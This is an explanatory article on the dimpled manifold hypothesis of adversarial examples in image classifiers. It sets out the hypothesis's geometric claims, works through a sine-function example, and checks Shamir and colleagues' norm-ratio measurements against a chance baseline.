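# The dimpled manifold hypothesis of adversarial examples and the debate over it

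## What are adversarial examples, and what about them needs explaining?

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural network misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a network may correctly label a photograph of a panda, but after a program changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice, the network labels it as something else, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it an ostrich, though the altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a human viewer.

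More than a decade later, researchers still don't agree on why this happens. The dimpled manifold hypothesis, proposed in 2021, is one attempt to explain it. It is a geometric claim about where a trained network places the border between classes relative to where real images lie.

### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Three image datasets recur throughout the debate. An image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. One from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. One from ImageNet, a large set of photographs, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 at the size networks usually take. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, an image's numbers are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, where n is the length of the list.

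The difference between two images is then an arrow from one point to the other. Its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate, is called the L2 length. With so many coordinates, invisible changes add up. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, which is two or three of the 255 steps of brightness on a screen, moves the image by 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55.

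A classifier gives each input one score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which their scores are equal and higher than those of all other classes. Making an adversarial example means moving an input a very short distance to cross this boundary.

The input gradient, g, is a vector of n numbers, one for each input coordinate, that give how fast a class score changes as that coordinate changes. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length, ‖g‖, is the rate of rise in that direction. A small step of length ε along g raises the score by about ε‖g‖. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by only about ε‖g‖/√n, because a random vector in n dimensions has very little of its length along any one direction. For CIFAR-10, √n is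 about 55, so a random step would typically have to be about 55 times longer to change the score by the same amount.

The same arithmetic gives a rough distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the next-highest score by a margin m, and let g now be the gradient of that margin. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the boundary is about m/‖g‖ away. So if tiny perturbations can change the classification, the gradient near natural images must be large relative to the margin. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for both the size of the gradient and its direction.

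In practice the slope changes along the way, so attackers take many small steps. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), and each round of it has four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
2. Rescale it to a fixed step size.
3. Add this step to the perturbation built up so far.
4. If the total perturbation now exceeds a set limit, cut it back to the limit, and trim any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

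Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD misses. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is, was nearly the same each time. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients would be unlikely to do much better. They limited the largest change in any single coordinate (the L∞ length), whereas most experiments on the dimpled manifold hypothesis limit the L2 length.

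### The surface on which images lie

An image made from 3,072 random numbers is coloured static, and so is almost every point in the space of possible images. Researchers therefore commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Rieck's *‘What is a Manifold?’, Redux* illustrates the idea with points on a circle, each with two coordinates, and appends 998 zeros to each point. The points are now in a space of 1,000 dimensions, but a single number, the angle, is still enough to locate each one.

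A sheet of paper hanging in a room is a better picture for what follows. The room has n = 3 dimensions and the sheet has k = 2, even if it curls. From any spot on the sheet, two independent directions stay within it, at least for a short distance. These are the tangent, or on-manifold, directions, and the flat plane they span is the tangent space at that spot. The perpendicular, or off-manifold, direction sticks straight out of the paper. The number of independent off-manifold directions, n − k, is the codimension, which is 1 here.

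For images the proportions are reversed. If the images in CIFAR-10 lay on a surface of 128 dimensions, the codimension would be 2,944. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize codimension in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* because a boundary may separate the classes well on the surface and still misclassify points just off it, and a high codimension leaves many directions in which to find such points. Strictly, "off-manifold" refers to directions in which data on the surface do not vary at all, but *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, which traces the problem to incomplete training, uses the term for directions in which the data vary a little and still carry useful information.

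Nobody has a formula for the surface of natural images, so experimenters estimate it, often with an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code of k numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. They are trained to make the rebuilt image close to the original. Because the decoder receives only k numbers, all its possible outputs lie on a surface of at most k dimensions, which serves as the estimate.

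An experimenter can find the on-manifold directions at an image by encoding it, slightly changing each of the k numbers in the code in turn, and recording how the decoded image changes. These k changes span the estimated tangent space. Any perturbation is the sum of its projection onto that space, which is the on-manifold part, and a perpendicular remainder. One weakness of this method is that the experimenter chooses k. Another is that the decoded image never exactly matches the original, so the tangent space is strictly the one at a nearby point.

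### What any explanation has to cover

Szegedy and colleagues reported that they found an adversarial example close to every sample they tried, on every network they studied. These networks included plain linear classifiers as well as deep networks, so depth alone cannot be the cause of adversarial examples.

The change is small, and its direction matters far more than its size. One of their MNIST networks made no errors on its training images. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise at 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise at 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. The decision boundary is therefore very close to the data in some directions but much further away in most others.

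People usually cannot tell what a perturbation is meant to do by looking at it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with a very simple classifier, which uses a weighted sum of pixels to distinguish 3s from 7s. The weights of such a classifier directly determine the most damaging change of a given size per pixel. A change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet the pattern bore no recognisable relation to the shapes of the two digits. How much a perturbation looks like static depends partly on how its size is limited. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attack changes blank background as much as the object, so the perturbation looks evenly grainy. An L2 limit lets the attack make larger changes to the pixels that matter most, and the result tends to form a halo around the object.

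This third fact also needs a qualification. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations several networks yield for one image brought out shapes that people could recognise, such as a frog. An explanation that implies perturbations carry no trace of the target class would therefore conflict with this result.

Perturbations made for one network often work on another. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples for an MNIST network with two layers of 200 units, and a separately trained network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. The first network misclassified 6.6% of the examples built for the second. Both networks classified the unaltered images perfectly, so the perturbations caused these errors. The transfer is partial, and its strength varies a good deal between pairs of networks,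 but independent accidents in two separate training runs would not produce it.

Finally, making a network resistant to attack tends to reduce its accuracy. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the network throughout training and the network learns from the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as minimising a maximum. The attacker picks the allowed perturbation that makes the loss largest, and training adjusts the network to make that loss as small as possible. They found that this requires a considerably larger network than ordinary classification, and their best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

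In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict in a simple artificial task. They also argued that robust networks learn different features, which agree better with what people see. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites seven earlier works that report a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But when Goodfellow and colleagues applied adversarial training to an MNIST network, its error on ordinary test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

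### Earlier explanations and the 2021 paper

By 2021, researchers had proposed at least four explanations for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to excess linearity. If a score is close to a weighted sum of n inputs, then changing every input by ε, each in the right direction, moves the score by ε times n times the average size of a weight. This total grows with n, while the individual changes stay tiny. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against the assumption that the score is nearly linear. Images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one.

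Other researchers appealed to high-dimensional geometry, where almost every point can lie close to any region that takes up more than a negligible share of the space. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that this argument explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a single gradient step finds one so easily. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that the decision boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

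Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The dimpled manifold model of adversarial examples in machine learning*, judged that adversarial examples still had "no simple testable explanation" and offered one. They propose that training first brings the decision boundary close to the image manifold and then bends it slightly around the training examples. Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, is best known as a cryptographer who co-invented the RSA encryption algorithm, for which he shared the Turing Award. Odelia Melamed was his doctoral student.

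Shamir had presented the idea in a talk at the Technion on 1 June 2021, and the talk's abstract, *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021), names three puzzles. The first is why images that a network confidently labels as cars, planes or frogs lie a tiny distance from almost any image of a cat. The second is why the change that makes a network label a cat as a car looks nothing like a car. The third is why a network trained on adversarial images with permuted labels still recognises most cats, even though nothing labelled "cat" in its training looked like one. Transfer between networks is not on this list, and the paper itself leaves it largely unexplained.

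The first version of the paper appeared online later that June, and the authors posted the second version in June 2022. The paper seems to have remained a preprint, a paper posted without peer review. The authors' own page cites it as a preprint. Melamed's *Publications* page, which is recent enough to include a paper for a 2026 computer-vision conference, lists a conference or workshop for most of her other papers but none for this one. As of April 2024, the *Odelia Melamed* entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, also listed only the preprint.

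## What does the dimpled manifold hypothesis claim?

The hypothesis offers an alternative to a picture of classifiers that Shamir and colleagues reject. In that picture, the training images form clusters, such as cats in one part of the input space and guacamole in another, and the decision boundary runs roughly halfway between them. To turn a cat image into an adversarial example, an attacker moves it towards the guacamole cluster until it crosses the boundary. In *The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks*, a lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, Shamir (2023) described this as the standard classroom account and pointed to a lecture in which Ian Goodfellow told students that the perturbation leads towards something like the centroid of the other class's images.

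Shamir found this unconvincing because perturbations look nothing like the target class. In one of his examples, a tiny perturbation made a network 99% confident that a cat was guacamole without making any part of the picture green or mushy. He also rejected an explanation he credited to the cryptographer Dan Boneh, that adversarial examples fall where the region a network labels "cat" doesn't quite match the region people would label "cat". If that were right, only images near the edge of the category would be vulnerable, but attacks work on almost any cat image.

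He built up the replacement from one dimension. Suppose images differ in only one quantity, colour, with cats at the grey end and guacamole at the green end. A trained network will place its boundary at some point in the middle. Now add a second quantity that is irrelevant to the classes and the same in every natural image, such as the brightness of the top-left corner. One would expect the boundary point to extend into a straight line perpendicular to the line of images, which is the wall again. Shamir claims that in slightly more complicated cases, the boundary runs almost *along* the line of images, just below the cats and just above the guacamole.

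In three dimensions, the data surface is a horizontal sheet at mid-height in a cube. In the old picture, the boundary consists of vertical partitions that run from floor to ceiling between the clusters. In the new one, the boundary is a nearly horizontal sheet that almost coincides with the data surface. It dips slightly under each cluster of cat images and rises slightly over each cluster of guacamole images, and these shallow dips and rises are the dimples. The network labels everything above the boundary as cat and everything below it as guacamole.

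For three classes, Shamir compared the input space to an apple cut into three wedges, one per class, with the natural images on a line along the core. The edge where the wedges meet weaves a little along the core, so each image falls just inside the correct wedge and close to the other two.

### The claims and their revision

The first version of the paper lists three testable claims:

1. Natural images lie on a manifold whose dimension k is much smaller than n.
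2. The decision boundaries of trained networks pass very close to this manifold.
3. The gradient of the network's confidence is large and points roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues regarded the first claim as common knowledge. They took the second to be equivalent to the known fact that almost any natural image has an adversarial example nearby. They therefore tested only the third, by measuring how much of a perturbation lies off the manifold. The equivalence is not quite exact, because a boundary made of many closely spaced walls, each crossing the data surface at right angles, would also pass close to every image. Such a boundary differs from a dimpled one in the direction of the shortest path across it, so the third claim contains most of the hypothesis's content.

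The second version makes two testable claims, that the decision boundary lies close to the image manifold and that the gradient is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. It assumes that natural images are low-dimensional. It also puts more emphasis on how training proceeds, with a fast clinging phase, when the boundary moves close to the manifold, and a slow dimpling phase, when the boundary bends to pass on the correct side of each training example.

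The authors also cut a lot of material in the revision. The largest cut was a set of experiments on artificial data, generated from 128 underlying numbers and placed in a 3,072-dimensional space. These were the paper's only high-dimensional tests in which the authors knew the data surface exactly, rather than estimating it with an autoencoder.

The hypothesis also offered answers to two puzzles. The "uniformity" puzzle was why the same attack needs perturbations of very similar L2 length for many different cats, when a wall between the classes would be closer to some cats than to others. Its answer was that the boundary lies at a nearly constant depth below all of them. The "vanishing gap" puzzle concerned adversarial training. If attacks push cats and guacamole across the wall towards each other, the two expanded clusters should meet and leave no room for a new boundary. In the dimpled picture,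 the cats move down and the guacamole moves up, so the sideways gap between the clusters doesn't change.

The first version also had a section on why people are not fooled. The authors suggested that evolution and early childhood train human vision to project whatever it receives onto the manifold of natural images, which would remove a perpendicular perturbation. They thought a similar projection might be the best future defence for networks, if someone could describe the manifold precisely enough. They reported no experiment on human vision, and the second version omits the section.

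### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show how the claims fit together. Let the data lie on the line z = 0, with x as the position along it, and let the network's score be

f(x, z) = sin(2πx) + Gz.

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. G is the rate at which the score rises as a point moves off the line. On the line, the score is sin(2πx), so class A runs from x = 0 to x = 0.5, class B runs from 0.5 to 1, and the classes keep alternating.

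The boundary is the set of points where f = 0, which gives z = −sin(2πx)/G, a wave along the data line. It runs below the line where the data are in class A and above it where they are in class B, and it is never more than 1/G from the line.

At x = 0.25, in the middle of a stretch of class A, the score is 1. Class B begins 0.25 away along the line. Straight down from the line, the score falls at the rate G and reaches zero at a depth of 1/G. With G = 10, that depth is 0.1, less than half the distance to class B along the line.

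A slanted route might be shorter still. The boundary point that lies a sideways distance u from the start has a squared distance of

u² + cos²(2πu)/G²,

because sin(2π(0.25 + u)) = cos(2πu). For the straight drop, u = 0 and the squared distance is 1/G². A slanted route is therefore longer than the straight drop whenever

u² > (1 − cos²(2πu))/G², or equivalently |u| > |sin(2πu)|/G.

Since |sin(2πu)| never exceeds 2π|u|, the inequality holds for every u except zero once G exceeds 2π (about 6.28), and the perpendicular route is the shortest. When G is below 2π, the inequality fails for small u, and the shortest route leans to one side. With G = 5, for example, the perpendicular route has a length of 0.2, but a route that goes 0.126 sideways and 0.141 down reaches the boundary after 0.189.

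The threshold, 2π, is also the steepest slope of the score along the data line, so the perpendicular route is shorter when the score changes faster off the line than it ever does along it. Even then, the gradient is exactly perpendicular only at the middle of each stretch. Elsewhere, its angle depends on the ratio of the two slopes. At x = 0.1, it leans about 27° away from the perpendicular with G = 10 and about 3° with G = 100.

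When G = 0, the boundary consists of vertical walls at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, as in the old picture. Every value of G gives the same scores on the data, so accuracy on any number of natural images can't distinguish a network with walls from one with a dimpled sheet. The hypothesis is that training produces networks with a large G.

### Why training might produce such a boundary

Shamir and colleagues give an intuitive account of training, which they do not prove. It begins with a network whose random weights put its boundary in a random place. If the boundary passes well above the data sheet in a region that contains both classes, the network labels everything there as guacamole. The authors reason that the guacamole images, which are already classified correctly, have no effect on the boundary. The cat images are misclassified, and each training step on one moves the boundary down towards it.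 Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the misclassified guacamole images move it up in the same way.

Training therefore always pushes the boundary towards the data, and the boundary ends up lying close to it. "The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" compares the boundary to a thin sheet of metal shaped by tiny hammer blows. Once the metal is close to the data, further blows only have to move it just past each example that is still on the wrong side, which produces the dimples.

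In ordinary training, contrary to one premise of this argument, an example keeps pushing after the network has classified it correctly. This is because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network's confidence rises. If p is the probability the network gives to "cat", then a cat image pushes the score for "cat" up with strength 1 − p, and a guacamole image pushes it down with strength p. Where the two classes are equally common and the network can't yet tell them apart, these pushes balance at p = 1/2, which is the boundary, so the argument's conclusion still holds there. But in a wide region that contains only cats, every push drives the boundary away from the data. The argument that the boundary clings to the data therefore works only if the classes are well mixed across the data surface.

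A network's confidence at a training example is roughly the slope of the score times the distance to the boundary. The steeper the slope off the surface, the shallower the dent the boundary needs around the example to give it a confident label. In the sine example, a score of 1 at x = 0.25 requires a dent of depth 1 when G = 1 but only 0.01 when G = 100. Shallower dents also let the boundary bend more gently. In this example, the boundary's own slope never exceeds 2π/G.

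The authors infer that training favours large gradients off the surface, because a gently bending boundary is easier to learn. They add that networks can produce such gradients because each unit sums a huge number of inputs. The inference about training is the least secure step, because the training loss in the sine example is the same for every G, so minimising it does not favour a steep function. Any preference for a large G would have to come from the network's structure, its starting weights or the way gradient descent changes them, and the intuitive account does not specify which.

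They also argue that a boundary that runs along the surface might be easier to find than one that cuts across it. If dozens of clusters of both classes are scattered over the sheet, a boundary made of walls has to wind between them, and passing to the left of one cluster can make it harder to get round the next. There would be many mediocre solutions and no obvious best one. A dimpled boundary has no such conflicts, because passing over one cluster does not interfere with passing under another.

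The first version suggests that this is why training from different random starts typically arrives at the same boundary. That is probably too strong, because adversarial examples transferred only partly between Szegedy and colleagues' two MNIST networks, which suggests that their boundaries only partly agreed near the data.

The hypothesis applies to data that curve through the input space, or to classes that no simple cut can separate. If the data surface is flat and a single flat cut separates the classes, the hypothesis predicts no dimples, because a boundary that leaves the surface has no advantage.

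### Demonstrations in two and three dimensions

In two or three dimensions, one can draw the whole boundary and watch it move. For the second version, the authors trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units. They fixed the output layer's weights at random values and trained only the first layer. They ran stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data.

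Shamir showed runs of this kind in his lecture. In one, points of two alternating colours lay along a horizontal line in a plane. The initial boundary was unrelated to the points. After 10 epochs it had begun to shift towards the line, and after 30 the two almost coincided. From then until epoch 100, the boundary developed small waves that put each point on the correct side. Runs with a diagonal line and with other random starting weights ended the same way.

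He then moved to three dimensions and coloured a flat sheet like a chessboard. The boundary settled close to the sheet and formed a dimple at each square. In another run, the points lay along a line in three-dimensional space, which has codimension 2. The boundary surface undulated gently where it followed the line but took erratic shapes elsewhere, where no data constrained it.

These runs show that the process the authors describe can happen. In each run, vertical walls between neighbouring points would have classified the data just as well, but training did not produce them. However, the conditions favour the hypothesis. The classes alternate at every step, which is the mixing that the clinging argument needs. The network is also very large for the task. In the plane, its first layer has 8,000 adjustable weights, not counting biases, to separate points on a single line. The codimension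 is only 1 or 2, far below any plausible value for photographs. A drawing of the boundary also does not explain why the score became steep off the line, which the intuitive argument leaves unexplained too.

### How the model accounts for the known facts

Shamir and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples starts from the fact that a classifier must label every point in the input space, including the vast majority that no natural image occupies. All real images of guacamole lie on the data surface, but beneath the cat images is a whole half-space of what they call pseudo-guacamole, which the network labels as guacamole only because it is on that side of the boundary. A cat image can therefore be right next to points labeled "guacamole" without the two classes interlocking like a fractal.

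This explanation covers adversarial examples that lie off the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which proposes a rival theory, argues that explanations based on the manifold can't be complete, because a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. The dimpled manifold hypothesis allows for these and implies only that they are further away than the ones off the manifold. In the sine example with G = 10, the other class is 0.25 away along the line and 0.1 away straight down. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why a network makes errors on the manifold that a person would not.

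The perturbations are tiny because the gradient is large. For a given margin, a large gradient is almost equivalent to a nearby boundary. The model adds a reason for the gradient to be large, which is that a large gradient keeps the dimples shallow. This explanation is only as strong as the intuitive argument behind it.

Shamir went further in his 2023 lecture. He said that he had since developed a quantitative version of the model, in which the average adversarial distance is about 1 whatever the dimension of the input, the type of network or the training examples. He gave these averages for the L2 distance:

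| Dataset | Between two images | To an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 9 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | 132 | 1.11 |

The distance between images grows almost fifteenfold from MNIST to ImageNet, while the adversarial distances differ by a factor of about 2.4, which does look constant by comparison. However, he had no time to give the derivation, and the adversarial distances in the first version of the paper vary more. There, attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed needed average perturbations of about 1.0 on MNIST, 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, a nearly sevenfold range. Adversarial distance depends on the network and on how much confidence it must assign to the wrong answer, so a universal constant would need a precise definition before anyone could test it.

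Under the model, the perturbation looks like noise because of its direction. Suppose the nearest guacamole image lies in the direction (1, 0, 0, …, 0). A random perpendicular direction of length 1 has a zero in the first place and tiny positive or negative numbers, about 1/√n in size, in all the others. For an ImageNet photograph, 1/√n is about 0.0026, less than one of a screen's 255 brightness steps. Such a change would look like faint static rather than guacamole.

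This explains well why perturbations don't resemble the target class, but less well why they look like noise. The calculation assumes a random perpendicular direction, but the off-manifold directions also include stripes, checkerboards and other regular patterns that natural images lack. The even grain of the best-known examples also comes partly from the L∞ limit. Under the L2 limit that the authors use, the perturbation forms a halo around the object, which perpendicularity alone does not predict.

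Finally, the model links the difficulty of making networks robust to the ease of training them. A steep score lets training move the boundary around the fixed images using only shallow dimples, but it also leaves the boundary so close that, once it is fixed, a small change can move an image across it. A defence that limits the score's slope in every direction therefore requires deeper dimples with sharper bends, which should be harder to learn, according to the model. In the sine example, doubling the distance straight down to the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 means halving G from 10 to 5, which increases the tilt of the boundary's steepest parts from 32° to 51°.

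The hypothesis also describes how adversarial training changes the decision boundary. If each adversarial example lies 2ε from its original, adding these examples to the training set turns the thin data surface into a layer of thickness 2ε. The dimples must become deeper by about the same amount, which takes more training. The boundary may also cut through small clusters because it can't turn sharply enough, and this lowers accuracy on ordinary images. This account fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs a considerably larger network.

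Still, geometry alone does not cause this loss of accuracy. In the sine example, G could fall to zero without changing any label on the data, and that would remove the perpendicular route. Accuracy falls only if the sharper boundary is hard for real networks to form, which may depend on the task. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no such loss on MNIST.

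## Are the perturbations perpendicular to the data manifold beyond what chance gives?

Shamir and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test the claim that the gradient is roughly perpendicular to the data manifold. The adversarial perturbations they measured were at angles of 74° to 80° to the estimated manifold, where 90° would be exactly perpendicular. These angles are little evidence for the hypothesis without a comparison to random directions, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a surface of much lower dimension.

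### How the measurement works

Shamir and colleagues use an autoencoder to estimate the tangent space at an image x. The autoencoder compresses x into a code of k numbers and decodes it into a reconstruction, x′. Slightly changing each number in turn shifts x′ in k directions, which span the estimated space.

They then run PGD on the image until the label changes, and call the resulting perturbation d. Its on-manifold part, d_on, is the combination of the k arrows that comes closest to d, much as a stick's shadow at noon is the closest the flat ground can come to matching the stick. The norm ratio compares the two lengths:

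R = ‖d‖ / ‖d_on‖.

R equals 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the surface. It is 1 when the perturbation lies within the surface and √2 (about 1.41) at 45°, and it grows without limit as the perturbation approaches the perpendicular.

The autoencoder for MNIST had k = 16, and the classifier was a small network with 98% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, k was 128 and the classifier was a seven-layer convolutional network with 93% accuracy. For ImageNet, k was 3,584 and the classifier was ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks, so the measurements on those two datasets include only test images from these classes.

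The authors also had to replace the layers of the borrowed decoder that used extra information from the encoder about where in the image the strongest responses had occurred. With that information, the decoder would have worked from more than k numbers, and its outputs would have filled a surface of more than k dimensions.

The attack limited the perturbation's L2 length and stopped as soon as the label changed. On ImageNet each step was 0.8 long, although a perturbation of about 0.15 is enough on average, so a single step should have succeeded on most images. When one step was enough, d is just the rescaled input gradient, and R measures the gradient's angle. On CIFAR-10 each step was 0.04 long, and the attack needed several steps.

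### The chance baseline

Suppose that d is a random vector, with n coordinates drawn independently from the same bell curve. Such a vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so one can rotate the axes until the first k of them lie in the tangent space without changing anything about its distribution. The squared length of the whole vector is then

r₁² + r₂² + … + r_n²,

and the squared length of its on-manifold part is the sum of the first k terms. Each term is equally large on average, so the on-manifold part has a share of about k/n of the squared length. Taking the square root of the inverse gives

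R ≈ √(n/k).

For CIFAR-10, k/n is 128/3,072, or 1/24, and √24 is about 4.9, so a random direction is about 78° from the surface. For the sheet of paper in a room, where k = 2 and n = 3, the same formula gives 1.22, or about 35°. Intuition from three dimensions is misleading here because most directions in a room are not close to perpendicular to the paper.

Shamir and colleagues derive the baseline in much the same way. They approximate the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages, which introduces a small error. The true average for a random direction is about 7.3 rather than 7 for MNIST and 4.93 rather than 4.90 for CIFAR-10.

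They also state that a value of R above the baseline indicates that the network favours off-manifold directions. But in the same sentence they add a much easier standard, that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45°. A random direction meets that standard almost every time once n is much larger than 2k, and in their experiments n is at least 24 times k.

### The measured ratios

| Dataset | n | k | Chance baseline | Measured R | Random angle | Measured angle |
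|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 82° | 74° |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 78° | 80° |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 81° | 80° |

The perturbations are more perpendicular to the data manifold than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and the difference there is small. On ImageNet they are slightly less perpendicular than random directions, and on MNIST they are much less so.

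The on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length is 1/R². For MNIST this is 7.4%, compared with 2.0% expected by chance. For CIFAR-10 it is 3.2%, compared with 4.2% by chance, and for ImageNet it is 3.3%, compared with 2.4%. If the perturbation follows the gradient, dividing each share by the number of directions it covers lets us compare how steep the network's score is in a typical direction of each kind. A typical on-manifold direction is about twice as steep as a typical off-manifold one on MNIST, and about 1.2 times as steep on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a typical off-manifold direction is about 15% steeper than an on-manifold one.

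The gradient is mostly off-manifold because most directions are off-manifold. CIFAR-10 has 2,944 off-manifold directions and 128 on-manifold ones, and the network's score changes at a similar rate along either kind.

Shamir and colleagues suggest that the ratio is low on MNIST because a linear classifier can handle the dataset well, which would make it resemble an artificial flat dataset on which they had measured a ratio of 1. This is plausible, since Goodfellow and colleagues had separated 3s from 7s using a weighted sum of pixels, with an error of only 1.6%. But it doesn't explain the result on ImageNet, where the ratio is also below chance even though no linear classifier on raw pixels separates the thousand classes well.

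The measurements do count against the old picture, in which the boundary consists of walls that cross the data surface at right angles. If that picture were correct, moving perpendicular to the surface would not change the score, and R would be 1. The measured values are far from 1, so if the estimated tangent spaces are roughly right, the shortest path out of a class leaves the surface steeply. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably say that its geometric claim goes no further than this and does not require R to exceed √(n/k).

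That defence gives up an important part of the hypothesis, though, which is its explanation of why the path leaves the surface. Training is supposed to make the score unusually steep off the manifold so that the dimples can stay shallow. A network whose score was equally steep in every direction, regardless of where the data lie, would have R at the chance baseline. The ratios measured on real images are close to that baseline, so they offer no evidence that training produced any special steepness.

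### Restricted attacks and a linear classifier

Shamir and colleagues also split each perturbation on the same three datasets into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and added only the on-manifold part to the image. On MNIST, this shifted the target class's score relative to the original class's by 8% of the shift that the whole perturbation caused. The figure was 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. They concluded that the networks change their answers mainly because of the off-manifold part.

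In the other experiment, they restricted the attack itself. At each step of PGD, they projected the gradient onto the estimated tangent space before rescaling it, which kept the whole perturbation on-manifold. In a second series of attacks, they kept only the off-manifold part of each gradient. To change the label, the on-manifold attacks had to move on average 364%, 623% and 570% of the unrestricted distance for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the off-manifold attacks needed only 103%, 101% and 102%.

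These look like separate confirmations, but a short calculation shows that they follow from R. Suppose that near the image the classifier is linear, so that the margin m between the two classes' scores falls at a constant rate. Let g be the gradient of the margin, and split it into perpendicular parts, g_on and g_off. The unrestricted attack follows g and reaches the boundary after a distance of m/‖g‖. The perturbation has the same direction as the gradient, apart from its sign, so

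R = ‖g‖ / ‖g_on‖.

An attack confined to the tangent space can use only g_on and has to travel m/‖g_on‖. Dividing by the unrestricted distance gives exactly R. An attack confined to the off-manifold directions has to travel m/‖g_off‖. By Pythagoras, ‖g_off‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖g_on‖² = ‖g‖²(1 − 1/R²), so its distance is

1/√(1 − 1/R²)

times the unrestricted one. Finally, the on-manifold part of the perturbation has 1/R of the length, and the score is only 1/R as steep along it. Its share of the effect is therefore 1/R².

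The table compares Shamir and colleagues' measurements with these predictions. It also gives the values for a tangent space chosen at random with the same number of dimensions.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold distance, measured | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Predicted from R | 368% | 559% | 550% |
| Random subspace | 700% | 490% | 648% |
| Off-manifold distance, measured | 103% | 101% | 102% |
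| Predicted from R | 104% | 102% | 102% |
| Random subspace | 101% | 102% | 101% |
| On-manifold share of effect, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Predicted from R | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Random subspace | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The predictions are good. The largest error is in the on-manifold distance on CIFAR-10, and the attack's step size may explain it. The on-manifold attack took steps ten times as long as the unrestricted one, 1.2 compared with 0.12. Both stopped only after the label had changed, so each overshot the boundary by roughly half a step. Subtracting half a step from each average distance lowers the CIFAR-10 figure to about 530%, compared with the predicted 559%. The same rough correction gives 358% for MNIST and 555% for ImageNet.

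The three experiments are therefore close to being one experiment, because R for each dataset is enough to predict the other figures, at least roughly. The finding that restricting attacks to off-manifold directions barely hinders them is especially weak evidence, since excluding any 128 of the 3,072 directions would hardly hinder an attack.

The agreement does show that these networks stay roughly linear over the distances involved. A network with a strongly dimpled boundary need not behave like that. In the sine example with G = 10, the score has no slope along the data line at x = 0.25, so R is infinite there, yet the other class is only 2.5 times as far away along the line as straight down. For the average image in these experiments, the score apparently does slope towards the other class along the estimated surface, and an on-manifold attack can follow that slope to the boundary. We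 would expect this if the boundary were tilted and nearly flat near the image. Dimples are still possible, because averages over many images could hide a good deal of curvature.

### Attacks confined to random directions

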